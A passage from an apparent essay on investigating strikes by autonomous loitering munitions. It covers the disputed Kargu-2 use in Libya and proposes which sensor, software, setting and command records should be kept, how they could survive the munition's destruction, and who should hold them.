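In the Tornado case, investigators knew what the weapon had done and asked why. But the public evidence doesn't establish whether the Kargu-2 in Libya chose its own targets.

The UN panel's claim of a "fire, forget and find" capability describes how the drones were programmed. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage with an analysis from The Verge, which notes that the panel did not say outright that a drone had killed anyone without human supervision. The panel also wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons pursued the retreating fighters, and the attackers were using artillery and rockets in the same offensive, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2.

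The panel was mainly investigating breaches of an arms embargo. Its report to the UN Security Council (2021) lists the Kargu-2 among the military equipment that the panel held Turkey responsible for transferring. To support that finding, the panel had to prove that the drone was in Libya, but it did not have to explain how the drone selected targets.

Turkish military sources gave a different account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that forces had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times, but said that the drones flew autonomously only to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, also said that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Both had an interest in denying autonomous use, but the panel published no technical evidence to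 contradict them.

Witnesses to the strike in Libya could not have determined whether the drone chose its own target. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that a drone choosing its own target looks the same from the ground as one under manual control. UNIDIR adds that even taking the weapon apart may not reveal what it can do.

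Judging whether an attack was lawful raises the same questions about distinction and precautions whether or not the drones killed anyone autonomously, so Nasu thinks it is a mistake, from a humanitarian point of view, to focus on their autonomy. But investigators also need to know whose decisions to examine. If an operator pressed a button, they would ask what the operator could see. If the drone selected the target, they would ask what the person who launched it knew about its ability to recognise fighters who were wounded or surrendering. Nasu argues that using such a weapon while knowing that it could not spare them may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter. Investigators would have known which of these inquiries to pursue if they had a log of the drone's operating mode and any commands it received.

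### What to record

For the lorry strike, investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data, with times and positions | What the munition could detect, and whether it followed the same vehicle throughout |
| The exact software version, including the trained classifier | Whether the score of 0.93 can be reproduced, and what changes it |
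| The target profile and its approval | What people meant to attack, and how the software represented it |
| The threshold and other settings at launch | Why 0.93 was enough, and who decided that |
| Images and scores for rejected candidates | Whether the munition passed over a better target, and how close other lorries came |
| Orders, boundaries, briefings and legal advice | What each person knew and decided |
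| Operating mode, link status and commands | Whether a person chose the target or could have stopped the attack |
| Every change to software, profile or settings | Who made it and why, and whether anyone repeated the tests |

Rejected candidates are the easiest to overlook because they were not struck. But if five pipe lorries had scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on earlier flights and been rejected, the army had a warning before anyone died.

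Human decisions need to be recorded as carefully as sensor data. A log entry that reads "Commander approved" is of little use without a record of what was on the commander's screen at the time.

### When the weapon destroys the evidence

A loitering munition usually destroys its own memory when it hits something. The Tornado's data recorder survived, but a small munition has little room for a protected recorder beside its warhead. It could instead send data back during the flight. At 25 frames a second, with 300,000 one-byte pixels per frame, a half-hour video comes to 13.5 gigabytes and would take 30 hours to send over a link that carries one megabit a second. A single frame would take 2.4 seconds, so the munition could send one for each of 100 candidate targets, along with their scores, in about four minutes. Compression would reduce all of these times.

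The enemy may jam a munition's data link, and transmitting makes the munition easier to find. Armed forces may choose an autonomous weapon because it works without a connection. The weapon could transmit only during short gaps in the jamming, or another drone could record the strike from a distance, but neither will always work.

Even then, most of the list would survive. The software, profile, threshold, boundaries and orders exist before launch, and the army can keep copies. It would lose the images and scores from the flight, but engineers could fly a camera over similar lorries at the same time of day and run the same software on the footage. If 40 of 50 pipe lorries scored above 0.90, this would be good evidence that the weapon was prone to the mistake, though it would not prove what happened on the road.

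Missing data should count differently in different proceedings. A defendant in a criminal trial is entitled to the benefit of the doubt, so lost records will often mean an acquittal. When a state is the defendant, a court could reasonably draw conclusions against it if the state held all the evidence and failed to keep records it could easily have kept. Human rights judges sometimes do this already. Without such a rule, a state would benefit from keeping poor records.

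### Who should hold the records

The unit that launched the munition has to collect the data because nobody else is there, but it should not have the only copy, since its own officers may be under investigation. The manufacturer understands the software best but has a commercial interest in defending it. An outside body would be more independent, but few armed forces would give it a working classifier during a war.

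A military prosecutor or inspector general outside the operational chain of command could hold a sealed copy. An outside body, such as a court or an oversight board with security clearance, could hold a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The hash reveals essentially nothing about how the munition works, so the army could deposit it without the risks of wider disclosure. Checking a file against its hash would show whether the file had changed since the deposit, but not whether it was complete or accurate to begin with. The deposit should therefore happen automatically, before launch for the settings and as soon as possible after the flight for the rest.

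The custodian would have to keep the records for a long time, because war crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction have no statute of limitations. The army would also have to preserve a computer that can run the classifier, or software that emulates one, because the classifier is useless as evidence if it can't be run.

Allies should agree on access before they fight together. The British board wrote that it could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. If the Americans had refused, the British would still have had the wreckage and the data recorder, but they might never have learned how broad the Patriot's criteria were.
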